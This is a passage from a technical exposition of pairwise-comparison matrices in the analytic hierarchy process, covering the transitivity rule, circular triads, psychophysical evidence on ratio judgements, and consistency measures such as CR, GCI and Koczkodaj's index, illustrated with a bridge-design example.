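The last two rows have the highest and the lowest weight for safety among all 16. In the last row, cost has a higher weight than safety, although the engineer said that safety was twice as important. Someone who asked only three questions would get one of these sets of weights and see no sign of a problem. Comparing how well the sets fit the answers doesn't rule any of them out either, because weights from a spanning tree are always Pareto efficient, as Furtado and Johnson (2026) note in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*. This means that no other weights match every answer at least as closely and at least one more closely.

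When some answers are missing, checking the triads is no longer enough. In an example from Furtado and Johnson's 2025 paper, an expert says that the first object is 2 times the second, the second is 1/3 of the third, the third is 5 times the fourth, and the first is 4 times the fourth. The expert leaves the other two pairs blank. Every triad includes a blank pair, so no triad can break the rule. But multiplying the first three answers gives 2 × 1/3 × 5 = 10/3 instead of 4, so no way of filling the blanks makes the matrix consistent. Furtado and Johnson prove that a partly filled matrix has a consistent completion exactly when the product around every cycle of given answers is 1. Their proof uses a spanning tree, which fixes all the weights. Any further answer closes a cycle with links in the tree, so a product of 1 forces that answer to agree with the weights.

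### The four triads of the bridge matrix

In a full matrix, checking every triad is enough to test whether the ratios multiply consistently. For each triad in the bridge example, the table compares the product through the intermediate criterion with the engineer's direct answer and gives the larger divided by the smaller.

| Triad | Product through the middle criterion | Direct answer | Mismatch |
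|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, cost, speed | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Safety, cost, appearance | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Safety, speed, appearance | 4 × 3 = 12 | 7 | 1.71 |
| Cost, speed, appearance | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 | 4.5 |

The triad of cost, speed and appearance is the least consistent by a wide margin. Cost and appearance also form a triad with safety. Safety is 7 times appearance and 2 times cost, which makes cost 3.5 times appearance. Both triads therefore suggest that the answer of 2 for cost against appearance is too low, though by different amounts.

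If the three triads that include safety obeyed the rule, the fourth would have to obey it too, because the analyst could calculate every entry from the safety row. In general, an analyst need only check the triads that contain one chosen object. For fifty contingencies, that means checking 1,176 triads instead of all 19,600, which is also the number of answers left over as checks.

### Taking logarithms

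Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the rule becomes

log a_ij + log a_jk = log a_ik

and each entry becomes a difference, log w_i − log w_j. It helps to use logarithms to base 2, where a ratio of 2 is one doubling, a ratio of 4 is two and a ratio of 8 is three. The objects then lie at points along a line, and the expert judges how many doublings separate each pair. If A lies one doubling above B, and B lies two above C, then A lies three above C. The engineer placed cost 1.58 doublings above speed and speed 1.58 above appearance, but cost only 1 doubling above appearance instead of 3.17.

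In this form, a matrix comparing three objects is a point in three-dimensional space, and its coordinates x, y and z are the logarithms of the three judgements. The consistent matrices are the points where x + y = z, which form a plane through the origin. With n objects, the space has n(n − 1)/2 dimensions, one for each judgement. Koczkodaj and colleagues show that the consistent matrices form a flat subspace of n − 1 dimensions, one for each judgement an expert must give to settle the rest. For the bridge, the space has six dimensions and the subspace has three.

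"Flat" here means that adding the logarithms of two consistent matrices, or multiplying the logarithms of one by any number, gives the logarithms of another consistent matrix. This is another reason to combine a group's answers with the geometric mean. If one member answers 2, 3 and 6 for a triad and another answers 4, 1 and 4, both sets of answers are consistent. Their ordinary averages are 3, 2 and 5, which break the rule because 3 × 2 is 6, not 5. Their geometric means are √8, √3 and √24, which obey it.

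The subspace also contains the origin, which is the matrix of ones. Koczkodaj and colleagues note that replacing the answers 3, 2 and 5 with 1, 1 and 1 removes all the inconsistency but gives a terrible approximation of the expert's judgments.

An inconsistent matrix is a point off the subspace, and each point on the subspace corresponds to exactly one set of weights, up to a common multiplier. Kułakowski and Smarzewski (2026) therefore observe, in *Efficient tensor bases for pairwise comparisons*, that any procedure for moving a matrix onto the subspace is a method for deriving weights. One obvious choice is to move to the nearest point by Euclidean distance, which is least squares on logarithms. Koczkodaj and colleagues give the example of a triad whose logarithms are 2, 3 and 7, where the rule requires the last to be 5. The nearest consistent triad is 2⅔, 3⅔ and 6⅓, so each logarithm changes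 by two thirds. They also show that measuring distance differently leads to different weights, and the transitivity rule does not determine which kind of distance to use.

### A consistent matrix on the wrong scale

Multiplying all the logarithms by 2 squares every entry. The answers 2, 3 and 6 become 4, 9 and 36, which are still consistent, but the weights change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. An expert could therefore exaggerate or understate every preference and still be perfectly consistent, so no check based on the rule would detect it. According to Pant and colleagues, Brunelli and Fedrizzi showed in 2015 that raising entries to a power is the only continuous way of intensifying all the preferences that keeps consistent matrices consistent.

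Most of the scales that convert words into numbers are not powers of one another, so an expert's judgments can be consistent on one scale and inconsistent on another. For example, the grades "weak", "weak" and "strong" for a triad break the rule on Saaty's scale, where they stand for 3, 3 and 5, but obey it on the geometric scale, where they stand for 4, 4 and 16.

Ramík and Vlach describe a similar limit in terms of measurement theory. Suppose an expert can say only which of two preferences is stronger, for example that safety exceeds cost by a larger ratio than speed exceeds appearance. Under certain regularity conditions, positive weights will represent these statements, but the weights are unique only up to a common multiplier and a common power, so 6, 3 and 1 would be as good as 36, 9 and 1. If Veit and Callero are right that experts often have no definite ratio in mind, some answers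 may support only weights of this kind, which would be enough to rank the criteria but not to divide a budget between them.

### Order without strength

Every consistent matrix also satisfies ordinal transitivity, the weaker rule about order alone, because the product of two numbers above 1 is itself above 1. The reverse is false, as the bridge matrix shows. Two cases with three objects show that the usual measure of inconsistency can rate a matrix that breaks the order as less inconsistent than one that keeps the order but gets the strengths wrong.

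In the first case, A is 1.1 times as important as B, B is 1.1 times as important as C, and C is 1.1 times as important as A. These judgments form a cycle, so there is no order of importance. But the preferences are so slight that the matrix is close to consistent. The product round the cycle is 1.331, λmax is 3.009, and the consistency ratio (CR), which AHP users normally want below 0.1, is about 0.01. The main methods of calculation give all three objects the same weight.

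In the second case, A is 9 times B, B is 9 times C, and A is 9 times C. The order is clear, but the rule requires A to be 81 times C, and the CR is about 0.5. Part of the inconsistency may come from the scale's maximum of 9. An expert with an obvious ranking therefore fails a test that an expert with no ranking passes easily. Whether this is a fault depends on how the weights will be used. An analyst who only wants a ranking has more reason to worry about the circle. One who wants to divide a budget has more reason to worry about the second case, because small errors in nearly equal weights have little effect on the division.

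Ramík and Vlach describe conditions between ordinal transitivity and the multiplication rule. They state them for preferences expressed as numbers from 0 to 1, but the conditions carry over directly to ratios. If A is at least as important as B and B at least as important as C, weak transitivity requires A to be at least as important as C. Moderate transitivity requires the ratio of A to C to be no smaller than the smaller of the other two ratios, and strong transitivity requires it to be no smaller than the larger. Any consistent matrix satisfies all three. In the bridge matrix, the three triads that include safety satisfy strong transitivity, since the direct answers of 4, 7 and 7 exceed both of the answers that lead to them. The triad of cost, speed and appearance fails even the moderate condition, because the direct answer of 2 is below both of the 3s. The three nines satisfy strong transitivity.

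### Circular triads

If an expert must prefer one object in every pair, there are only two kinds of triad. Either one object beats both of the others, which leaves a clear order, or each object beats one and loses to one, as in the 1.1 example. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith studied the second kind, known as circular triads, in 1940, and Pant and colleagues credit them with the first index of inconsistency. No weights can agree with all three preferences in a circular triad, since w_A > w_B, w_B > w_C and w_C > w_A cannot all be true.

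It is easy to count circular triads without inspecting every triad. A triad with a clear order has exactly one object that beats the other two. An object that wins s of its comparisons is the winner in s(s − 1)/2 triads, because any two of the objects that it beats form such a triad with it. Subtracting these from the total number of triads leaves the circular ones:

number of circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of s_i(s_i − 1)/2 over all objects

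In the bridge matrix, safety wins 3 comparisons, cost 2, speed 1 and appearance 0. The criteria therefore beat 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 pairs of other criteria, one pair in each of the four triads, so no triad is circular.

The number of circular triads is largest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible among the objects. If n is odd, every object can win (n − 1)/2 comparisons, and the formula gives a maximum of (n³ − n)/24. If n is even, the objects cannot all have the same number of wins, and the maximum is (n³ − 4n)/24. An expert who tossed a coin for every pair would make a quarter of the triads circular on average, since two of the eight equally likely outcomes for a triad are circular.

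| Objects | Triads | Most that can be circular | Average with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 35 | 14 | 8.75 |
| 9 | 84 | 30 | 21 |

With more than five objects, even the most contradictory expert possible judges most triads consistently. A raw count of contradictory triads therefore means little until the analyst compares it with the maximum possible or with the average if coin tosses decided every comparison.

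The count uses only the direction of each answer. Furtado and Johnson (2026) treat these directions as a tournament, in which every object plays every other once, and note that the matrix cannot be recovered from the tournament because the strengths of the answers are lost. But if the answers contain no ties and no circular triads, the tournament puts the objects in a single order, and there are weights that match the direction of every answer.

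Ties allow more kinds of contradiction, as when an expert judges that A beats B and B beats C, but that A and C are equal. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the count of inconsistent triads to comparisons with ties. Among four objects, at most two of the four triads can be inconsistent without ties, but all four can be when ties are allowed. This happens when A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while the expert judges A equal to C and B equal to D.

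## Why real judgements break the rule

A table of ratios between weights always obeys the transitivity rule. An expert's answers have to obey it only if three things are true:

- Every object has a single quantity of importance.
- The expert perceives how many times larger one object's quantity is than another's.
- The number that the expert gives is the ratio that the expert perceives.

When the answers break the rule, one of these assumptions has failed or the expert has made a random error. Saaty allowed for random errors in his model, a_ij = (w_i/w_j) × e_ij, where the error e_ij is close to 1 for a good judge. Such errors come from lapses of concentration, rounding and slips in mental arithmetic. They push some answers up and others down, so they partly cancel out when an expert compares every pair. A false assumption can push the answers the same way every time, in which case extra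 comparisons don't reduce the error.

### Is there one quantity to compare?

Suppose an engineer ranks three bridge designs on three criteria:

| | Safety | Cost | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best** | Arch | Beam | Cable |
| **Middle** | Beam | Cable | Arch |
| **Worst** | Cable | Arch | Beam |

If the engineer prefers whichever design wins on more criteria, the arch beats the beam, the beam beats the cable bridge, and the cable bridge beats the arch, each by two criteria to one. Recording every win as a 2 gives a matrix that breaks the rule badly. The first two wins imply that the arch's entry against the cable bridge should be 4, but it is 1/2. The engineer has made no mistake, because a different pair of criteria decides each comparison and the designs have no single quantity of merit for the answers to measure.

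Sports results can similarly form a circle, because a team's style may suit it against some opponents and not others. Saaty thought that an analyst has to accept such circles as facts. The AHP avoids many of them by having the expert compare designs on one criterion at a time. But the expert still has to compare the criteria, and "importance" can mean as many things as "merit". In the bridge matrix from the first section, the engineer may have thought about the price of delays when comparing cost with speed, and about public opinion when comparing cost with appearance. The two judgements would then be about different kinds of importance, so no rule of arithmetic would connect them.

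Because of this problem, Crawford and Williams argued that their way of calculating weights was better than Saaty's only for problems of the kind Saaty describes. Their RAND colleagues Veit and Callero suspected that many problems are not of that kind. If they are right, there are no true weights behind the answers to those problems for a better method of calculation to find.

### Ratios or differences

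Even when the quantity exists, people may not perceive its ratios. Suppose four objects measure 1, 3, 4 and 7. The ratio of 4 to 1 is larger than the ratio of 7 to 3, but the difference between 4 and 1 is smaller than the difference between 7 and 3. Someone who can judge both ratios and differences should therefore order these two pairs differently depending on which they are asked about.

People usually seem to carry out the same mental operation whether they are asked to judge ratios or differences, as Birnbaum's theory of ratio judgements predicts. Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) report this for most sensations, including loudness and heaviness. There are exceptions, including an experiment in which people judged distances on their mental maps.

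Whether such answers obey the rule depends on how people turn a difference into a number. An expert who doubles the number with each step, as on the geometric scale, gives consistent answers, while one who adds 1 for each step, as on Saaty's scale, often does not. Neither expert perceived a ratio, so a consistent matrix does not prove that the person who filled it in perceived ratios.

### When "six" does not mean six

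The remaining assumption is that people use number words as a mathematician would. S. S. Stevens took this for granted when he asked people for ratios of loudness or brightness. In 1996 the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens worked out what would have to be true for Stevens to be right. He distinguished the numerals that people say from the numbers that scientists calculate with. Narens and Duncan Luce developed theories, called separable representations, in which a function W converts the numerals into the numbers. If a person calls one sound p times as loud as another, the ratio between the two sensations is W(p), which need not be p.

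Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri (2010), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, applied this idea to pairwise-comparison matrices. Their model is

a_ij = W⁻¹(w_i / w_j) × e_ij

Here W⁻¹ is the inverse of W, so it turns the ratio the expert perceives into the number the expert states. If W leaves every number unchanged, this model is the same as Saaty's.

A mild distortion is enough to produce the answers 2, 3 and 4 in the example that opens Crawford and Williams's report. Suppose an expert perceives ratios of 2, 3 and 6, which are perfectly consistent, but reports each ratio r as r × e^(−0.07 (ln r)³). The answers are 1.95, 2.73 and 4.01, which round to 2, 3 and 4. The expert makes no random errors, so asking again would produce the same answers.

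Because W always increases, a larger perceived ratio gets a larger number, so distortion alone can't turn a clear ranking into a cycle.

Narens identified two properties that experimenters can test. A listener might adjust a tone until it sounds twice as loud as a standard, then adjust a second tone until it sounds three times as loud as the first.

- **Commutative property:** doubling and then tripling leads to the same tone as tripling and then doubling.
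- **Multiplicative property:** doubling and then tripling leads to the same tone as making the standard six times as loud in one step.

A step of 2 followed by a step of 3 multiplies the sensation by W(2) × W(3). The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the commutative property holds for any W. The multiplicative property also requires W(2) × W(3) = W(6), which only some functions satisfy. Narens proved that if the commutative property holds, along with some technical conditions, the person's sensations form a ratio scale. A scientist can take the person's numbers at face value only if the multiplicative property holds too. Bernasconi and colleagues note that the multiplicative property is the transitivity rule in another form.

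### Tones, lights and circles

Ellermeier and Faulhammer tested both properties on ten people, including themselves. The listeners heard a standard tone over headphones, usually at 40 or 55 decibels, and pressed buttons to adjust a second tone until it sounded two, three, five, six or seven times as loud. In other trials they doubled the loudness of a tone they had produced by tripling, or tripled the loudness of one they had produced by doubling. Each person made every kind of adjustment 15 times.

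Starting from 40 decibels, one typical listener reached 86.5 decibels by doubling the loudness and then tripling it, and 86.9 by tripling and then doubling. When asked to make the sound six times as loud in one step, the same listener stopped at 81.9. Across the group, the commutative property held in 17 of 19 tests. The researchers went on to check the multiplicative property in 17 tests, and it failed in 16.

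The gap averaged about 5 decibels, roughly five times the smallest difference that people can hear. Doubling and tripling even gave a louder tone than the instruction "seven times as loud". Ellermeier and Faulhammer checked whether taking two steps was itself the cause by having two of the listeners first match the standard and then make the result six times as loud. The gap remained.

In a parallel study of the brightness of circles on a screen, Peißner found that the commutative property held for 8 of 11 people, while the multiplicative property failed for 9 of the 10 he tested for it. Zimmer (2005) asked listeners for fractions of a loudness instead of multiples and got much the same result. *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions* (Ellermeier and Kattner, 2026) lists further experiments with this pattern, including work on loudness by Steingrimsson and Luce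 (2005) and later studies of the size of circles and the duration of tones.

Musical intervals are an exception. Kattner and Ellermeier (2014), in *Fractionation of pitch intervals*, asked 10 musicians and 11 non-musicians to adjust the interval between two tones to a third, a half or two thirds of a standard interval. Both properties held for most people in both groups. But only the musicians took proper account of whether the standard was an octave or a larger interval, so it is doubtful that the non-musicians were judging ratios of the intervals they heard.

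Criteria such as safety and appearance differ in kind, and the closest parallel in these experiments is comparing a sound with a light. Ellermeier and Kattner gave 13 people instructions such as making a sound twice as loud as a light was bright. Most people still satisfied the commutative property. But going from a sound to a light and back to a sound usually ended at a different loudness from making the same two steps with sounds alone. Ellermeier and Kattner think people use different reference points when they switch between senses. If experts do something similar with criteria, the result of multiplying through an intermediate object will depend on what kind of object it is.

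All of these experiments concern sensations, and participants adjusted a stimulus to fit a number, whereas in the AHP people supply the number. Narens thought that his conditions apply to both tasks, but this needs to be tested separately.

### Five cities seen from Milan

Bernasconi and colleagues ran such a test with 69 economics undergraduates at the University of Insubria in Italy. The students compared the distances of five Italian cities from Milan. For each of the ten pairs, they said which city was farther away and how many times farther, using a whole number from 1 to 9. The researchers paid the students in proportion to their accuracy.

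| City | Share of the total distance | Distance relative to Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Turin | 0.052 | 1.0 |
| Venice | 0.103 | 2.0 |
| Rome | 0.204 | 4.0 |
| Naples | 0.274 | 5.3 |
| Palermo | 0.368 | 7.1 |

This design removes some of the other explanations for inconsistency. Each city has one distance from Milan, so there is a single quantity to judge. No ratio exceeds 9, so the scale's upper limit does not force anyone to break the rule. Rounding also has little effect. A student who knew every distance and rounded each ratio to a whole number would produce a principal eigenvalue λmax of about 5.04, compared with 5 for perfect consistency. The researchers also report similar results from an earlier, similar experiment in which people could answer with any number.

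They estimated each student's weights and distortion together. Their equation for the logarithm of an answer is

ln a_ij ≈ z + β₃z³ + random error, where z = ln w_i − ln w_j

The equation has no constant because an object is always 1 times itself, and no z² term because of the reciprocal rule. The coefficient β₃ therefore measures the simplest distortion possible in a reciprocal matrix. If β₃ is zero, the equation is Saaty's model in logarithms.

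For 47 of the 69 students, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that their numbers stood for the ratios they perceived. Most students understated the ratios, by more as the ratios got larger, and only four tended to overstate them. For five students the fitted curve did not rise throughout, so their answers could break ordinal transitivity as well.

The researchers then asked how much of the inconsistency came from distortion and how much from random error. For each student, they calculated λmax from the original answers, from the answers with the estimated random error removed, and from the answers with both the error and the distortion removed. Removing the random error lowered λmax only a little. Removing the distortion as well brought it down to 5. They concluded that distortion causes most of the inconsistency.

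The evidence is that removing the random error changed so little. The drop to 5 is not evidence by itself, because a matrix made from weights is consistent by construction. The evidence is fairly strong for the group but weaker for any one student. Each student gave ten answers, and the equation uses five of them to estimate four independent weights and β₃. With only five left, the curve for a particular student may have absorbed some of that student's random error.

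It is also hard to say what shape the distortion has in general, because the loudness experiments found the opposite pattern. After doubling and tripling the loudness, Ellermeier and Faulhammer's listeners reached a tone that was more than seven times as loud as the standard, by their own use of numbers. If they had filled in a matrix in the same way, their direct answer would have been larger than 2 × 3, whereas the students' direct answers tended to be smaller than the product. Adjusting a tone may involve different distortions from naming a number, and judgements of distance may be distorted differently from judgements of sound.

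Bernasconi and colleagues suggest that an analyst could use an expert's estimated curve, W, to convert the answers into proper ratios before calculating weights, or could use the curves to warn experts that they tend to understate large ratios. The correction would make almost no difference for the 22 students whose answers showed no clear distortion, since their new weights were nearly the same as those from the usual methods.

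### Answers that agree and are wrong

As the squared answers 4, 9 and 36 showed in the previous section, some distortions leave no trace in the matrix. If an expert perceives a ratio r and says f(r), the answers always obey the rule only when

f(x) × f(y) = f(x × y)

for all ratios x and y. Saaty used this equation to prove what he called the eigenvalue power law. Its general solution is f(x) = x^a, so consistent answers recover some power of the true weights. For the squared answers the power is 2.

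Stevens had found powers from about 0.3 for loudness to about 4 for electric shocks. With a power of 0.3, the same three ratios become 1.23, 1.39 and 1.71, and the weights change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.42, 0.34 and 0.24. An object that deserves a tenth of the budget gets almost a quarter, and the matrix is still consistent.

Saaty expected, but did not show, that the power equals 1 when people draw on knowledge instead of their senses. The method of Bernasconi and colleagues can't test this from the answers alone, because their equation sets the coefficient of z to 1 and so treats a pure power as no distortion. Detecting a pure power requires comparing the answers with true values.

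### Saaty's tests against known values

In one of Saaty's tests, a single judge compared the distances of six cities from Philadelphia.

| City | Distance in miles | True share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 7,449 | 0.361 | 0.397 |
| Cairo | 5,729 | 0.278 | 0.263 |
| London | 3,658 | 0.177 | 0.164 |
| San Francisco | 2,732 | 0.132 | 0.116 |
| Chicago | 660 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Montreal | 400 | 0.019 | 0.027 |

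The order is right and most shares are close, although Montreal's is about 40 per cent too high. The root-mean-square error is about 11 per cent of the average share. The textbook chapter *Instructive Examples* describes the judge as an experienced air traveller who thought only of the boredom of each flight, not of actual times or distances.

The individual answers are much less accurate than the shares. The traveller judged Tokyo to be 3 times as far as Cairo, when it is 1.3 times as far, and Cairo to be 7 times as far as Montreal, when it is 14 times as far. The traveller overstated all eight of the true ratios below 5 and understated all seven above 5. Four of those seven are greater than 9, the highest number on the scale. The shares are still fairly accurate because the two kinds of error largely offset each other.

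In another test, judges stood beside a light and compared the brightness of four identical chairs at 9, 15, 21 and 28 yards. The illumination of an object falls with the square of its distance from the light, so each chair's true share of the total brightness can be calculated from these distances.

| Distance of chair | True share | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 yards | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
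| 15 yards | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 21 yards | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 28 yards | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

According to *Instructive Examples*, the judges in the first trial were Saaty's children, aged 5 and 7, who answered in words. The judge in the second was his wife, who was not present for the first. The children's consistency ratio was 0.14, above the usual limit of 0.1, but the shares derived from their answers were within 0.02 of the true ones. In both trials the judges overstated five of the six ratios and understated the largest.

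Some psychophysicists told Saaty that his method would do worse over greater distances, because perceived brightness does not grow in proportion to light. If perceived brightness grew as the square root of the light, the shares should have been about 0.43, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.14, far from the results of either trial. Saaty suggested that people might have compensated for distance when they judged the illumination. They could see how far away each chair was, so the test may not have measured brightness alone.

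Saaty also had someone lift five objects, from a small attaché case to a typewriter, and compare their weights. Every estimated share was within about 0.02 of its true value. He reported good results when he repeated the light experiment with more objects and other distances, and a test on the wealth of nations gave similar agreement.

These tests show that ratio judgements can produce accurate weights, but they used too few judges to show how often this happens. How far errors offset each other also depends on how much the objects differ, which may be why the 1 to 9 scale did badly in the Naples experiment, where few of the true ratios were large.

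Distance, light and weight exist whether or not anyone judges them. Success in comparing them is no evidence that the importance of safety is the same kind of quantity. For criteria, the analyst has no true values to check the answers against and can check only how well the answers agree with each other.

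## Measuring how inconsistent a matrix is

Experts cannot be expected to be perfectly consistent. *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026) reports that only 343 of the 24,137,569 ways to fill in a matrix for four objects on the 1 to 9 scale obey the transitivity rule. An analyst therefore needs a measure of how far a matrix departs from the rule and a limit on how much departure to accept. Most use Saaty's measure and limit.

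### From λmax to the consistency ratio

The principal eigenvalue λmax equals n for a consistent matrix and exceeds n for any other. The proof of this also shows what the excess consists of. For each pair of objects, let y be the expert's answer divided by the ratio of the two derived weights. The pair then contributes

y + 1/y − 2

which is zero when the answer matches the weights and grows as they move apart in either direction. It is 0.03 when the answer is 20 per cent too high, 0.5 when it is twice too high and 2.25 when it is four times too high. Adding up the contributions of all the pairs and dividing by n gives λmax − n.

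For the bridge matrix, λmax is 4.196, so the excess over 4 is 0.196. The three comparisons among cost, speed and appearance account for 98 per cent of that excess.

Larger matrices have more pairs, so Saaty divided the excess by n − 1 to get the consistency index (CI):

CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1)

The consistency index is half the average contribution per pair. It also equals minus the average of the n − 1 eigenvalues other than the largest, because the eigenvalues always add up to n. In a consistent matrix, those other eigenvalues are all zero. Bozóki and Csató think "inconsistency index" would be a better name, since a matrix is either consistent or it is not.

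The CI of the bridge matrix is 0.196/3, or 0.065. Saaty showed that if the errors are small, their variance is approximately twice the CI. Here the variance is about 0.131 and its square root is 0.36, so the engineer's answers typically differ from the ratios of the weights by about 36 per cent.

To judge whether a CI is large, Saaty compared it with the CI of matrices filled in at random. Each entry above the diagonal is drawn from the 17 values on the scale, which are the whole numbers from 1 to 9 and their reciprocals. The average CI of many such matrices is the random index (RI), and the consistency ratio is

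CR = CI/RI

The usual standard accepts a matrix if its CR is below 0.1. Saaty's first values of RI, from 1977, came from only 50 matrices of each size. The table in his later books, which Obata and Shiraishi reproduce, is somewhat different:

| Objects | RI in 1977 | RI in the later table | CI at which CR reaches 0.1 (later table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.416 | 0.58 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.851 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
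| 5 | 1.115 | 1.12 | 0.112 |
| 7 | 1.345 | 1.32 | 0.132 |
| 9 | 1.315 | 1.45 | 0.145 |
| 15 | 1.466 | 1.59 | 0.159 |

The bridge matrix has a CR of 0.077 with the 1977 value and 0.073 with the later one, so it passes.

For three objects, the average CI can be computed exactly, without a random sample. Let m be the mismatch of the triad, which is the larger of the direct answer and the product through the intermediate object, divided by the smaller. Then λmax = 1 + m^(1/3) + m^(−1/3), and the average CI over all 4,913 possible matrices is 0.524. The average from Saaty's sample of 50 was well below this, and the value in the later table is above it.

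An expert who thinks that A is 5 times B and B is 5 times C has to enter 9 instead of 25 for A against C, because the scale stops at 9. The mismatch is 25/9, which gives a λmax of 3.117 and a CI of 0.059. The CR is 0.14 with the 1977 value of RI, 0.10 (just over the limit) with the later table and 0.11 with the exact average. The expert therefore fails the test with all three RI values, despite having perfectly consistent opinions. With the exact average, a triad passes only if its mismatch is below about 2.6.

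### Where the 0.1 limit comes from

Saaty first treated the question as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the expert is perfectly consistent apart from small random errors. A large enough CI would count against this hypothesis. A proper test requires the probability distribution of CI for such an expert, which he did not have. He believed that its variance was about twice its mean, so he proposed dividing CI by the square root of 2 × CI and accepting the matrix if the result was below 1. For the flight distances from Philadelphia, CI was 0.09 and the result was 0.21.

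This test is far too lenient. It accepts any CI up to 2, and the matrices Saaty filled at random on the 1 to 9 scale had an average CI below 1.5 at every size.

Alternatively, he proposed accepting the matrix if CI was no more than about a tenth of the random average for its size. The 1977 paper gives no argument for that number. According to Obata and Shiraishi, Saaty also proposed 0.1 as a limit for CI, with no theoretical basis, and then applied the same number to CR to allow for the size of the matrix. The change made little difference for four objects, where a CI of 0.1 equals a CR of 0.11, but it relaxed the standard for nine objects, where the same CI equals a CR of 0.07.

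A CR below 0.1 therefore means that the CI of the expert's answers is less than a tenth of the average CI of random answers. With three objects, this is weak evidence that the expert thought about the questions, because about a fifth of all possible matrices pass. Far fewer random matrices pass when there are more objects, since every triad is another chance for random answers to contradict each other.

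The usual values of the random index (RI) also apply only when the expert has answered every question. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) explains that analysts need other values when some answers are missing, and *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) adds that these values depend on which answers are missing as well as how many.

### The worst triad

CR is a kind of average, so a matrix can pass even if one of its triads is very inconsistent. If the engineer had compared only cost, speed and appearance, the mismatch of 4.5 would have produced a CR of about 0.24, more than twice the limit. With the same three answers, the matrix passes once the engineer also compares each of these criteria with safety, because the other three triads are only mildly inconsistent.

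Waldemar Koczkodaj proposed in 1993 to judge a matrix by its worst triad. With m as the mismatch of a triad, his index is

K = the largest value of 1 − 1/m over all triads

K is 0 for a consistent matrix and approaches 1 as the worst mismatch grows. It is 1 − 1/4.5, or 0.78, for the bridge matrix and 0.64 for the matrix of the expert who had to enter 9 instead of 25. The bridge matrix is therefore the more inconsistent of the two by K, although its CR is lower.

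The index has the practical advantage of identifying the three answers that clash most, and it doesn't depend on any method of calculating weights. Kułakowski (2014), in *On the Properties of the Priority Deriving Procedure*, proved that it also limits how far Saaty's weights can stray from the answers. No ratio of two weights can differ from the corresponding answer by more than a factor of 1/(1 − K), which is 4.5 for the bridge. He also proved that

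CI ≤ 1/(1 − K) − 1

so a K below 0.0909 guarantees a CI below 0.1. This guarantee is of little use on Saaty's scale. The smallest mismatch that whole numbers from 1 to 9 and their reciprocals can produce, short of none at all, is 10/9, which arises when an expert says 2, 5 and 9. That already makes K equal to 0.1, so only perfectly consistent matrices qualify.

### Squared errors on a logarithmic scale

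Crawford and Williams proposed a measure to go with their own way of calculating weights, which uses the geometric mean of each row. Analysts now call it the geometric consistency index (GCI):

GCI = 2/((n − 1)(n − 2)) × the sum of (ln a_ij − ln(w_i/w_j))² over all pairs

Each term is the squared difference between the logarithm of an answer and the logarithm of the ratio that the weights imply. For the bridge matrix the six terms add up to 0.758, and the GCI is a third of that, 0.25.

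The divisor, (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, is the number of answers left over as checks once n − 1 of them have fixed the weights. Dividing by the number of checks is the standard statistical way to estimate the variance of the errors. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so the engineer's answers seem to be too high or too low by a factor of about e^0.5, or 1.65. The estimate is rough because it rests on only three checks.

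Grzybowski (2015), in *New results on inconsistency indices*, credits Aguarón and Moreno-Jiménez with bringing the GCI into practice in 2003 and proposing limits for it. They based the limits on its relation to CI. When the errors are small, GCI is about 2n/(n − 2) times CI, so a CR of 0.1 corresponds to a GCI of about 0.31 for three objects, 0.36 for four and 0.37 for five or more. The bridge matrix is within the limit, with a GCI of 0.25, but the matrix of the expert who had to enter 9 instead of 25 exceeds it, with 0.35.

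These limits also show how lenient the 0.1 standard is. A GCI of 0.37 means a typical answer is off by a factor of about 1.8. An expert could make errors of about that size throughout, such as answering 7 where the weights imply 4, and the matrix would still be close to acceptable.

### Counting instead of measuring

The number of circular triads measures contradictions in the order of the objects and does not depend on the strength of the answers. The bridge matrix has none out of a possible two. The table compares the measures for this matrix and two triads from earlier sections. CR uses the exact random index for three objects and the later table's value for four.

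| Matrix | CR | GCI | K | Circular triads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge criteria | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0 of at most 2 |
| Answers 5, 5 and 9 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0 of at most 1 |
| A slight cycle, 1.1 each time | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1 of at most 1 |

CR, GCI and K always rank three-object matrices in the same order of inconsistency, because each depends only on the mismatch of the single triad. With four or more objects, their rankings can differ. The count of circular triads can rank matrices differently from the other three measures at any size, and only this count identifies the slight cycle as a problem.

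### Three objects and nine objects

An analyst who applies the same limit to a matrix of three objects and a matrix of nine assumes that the limit means the same for both. Obata and Shiraishi derived a requirement from this assumption. If an expert compares five objects and the analyst then deletes one, along with its row and column, the remaining answers are the ones the expert would have given without that object, so the smaller matrix should on the whole be about as consistent as the larger one. Deleting an object whose comparisons conflict with the rest will improve consistency, and deleting one whose comparisons fit may worsen it, so they require equality only on average. An index has the average-preserving property if its value for a matrix of n objects always equals the average of its values for the n matrices formed by deleting one object.

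One index that has the property is CI*, which Peláez and Lamata proposed in 2003. It is the average of m + 1/m − 2 over all the triads. It has the property because each triad appears in n − 3 of the n smaller matrices, all except the three formed by deleting one of its objects. Every triad therefore has the same weight in the overall average as in the original matrix.

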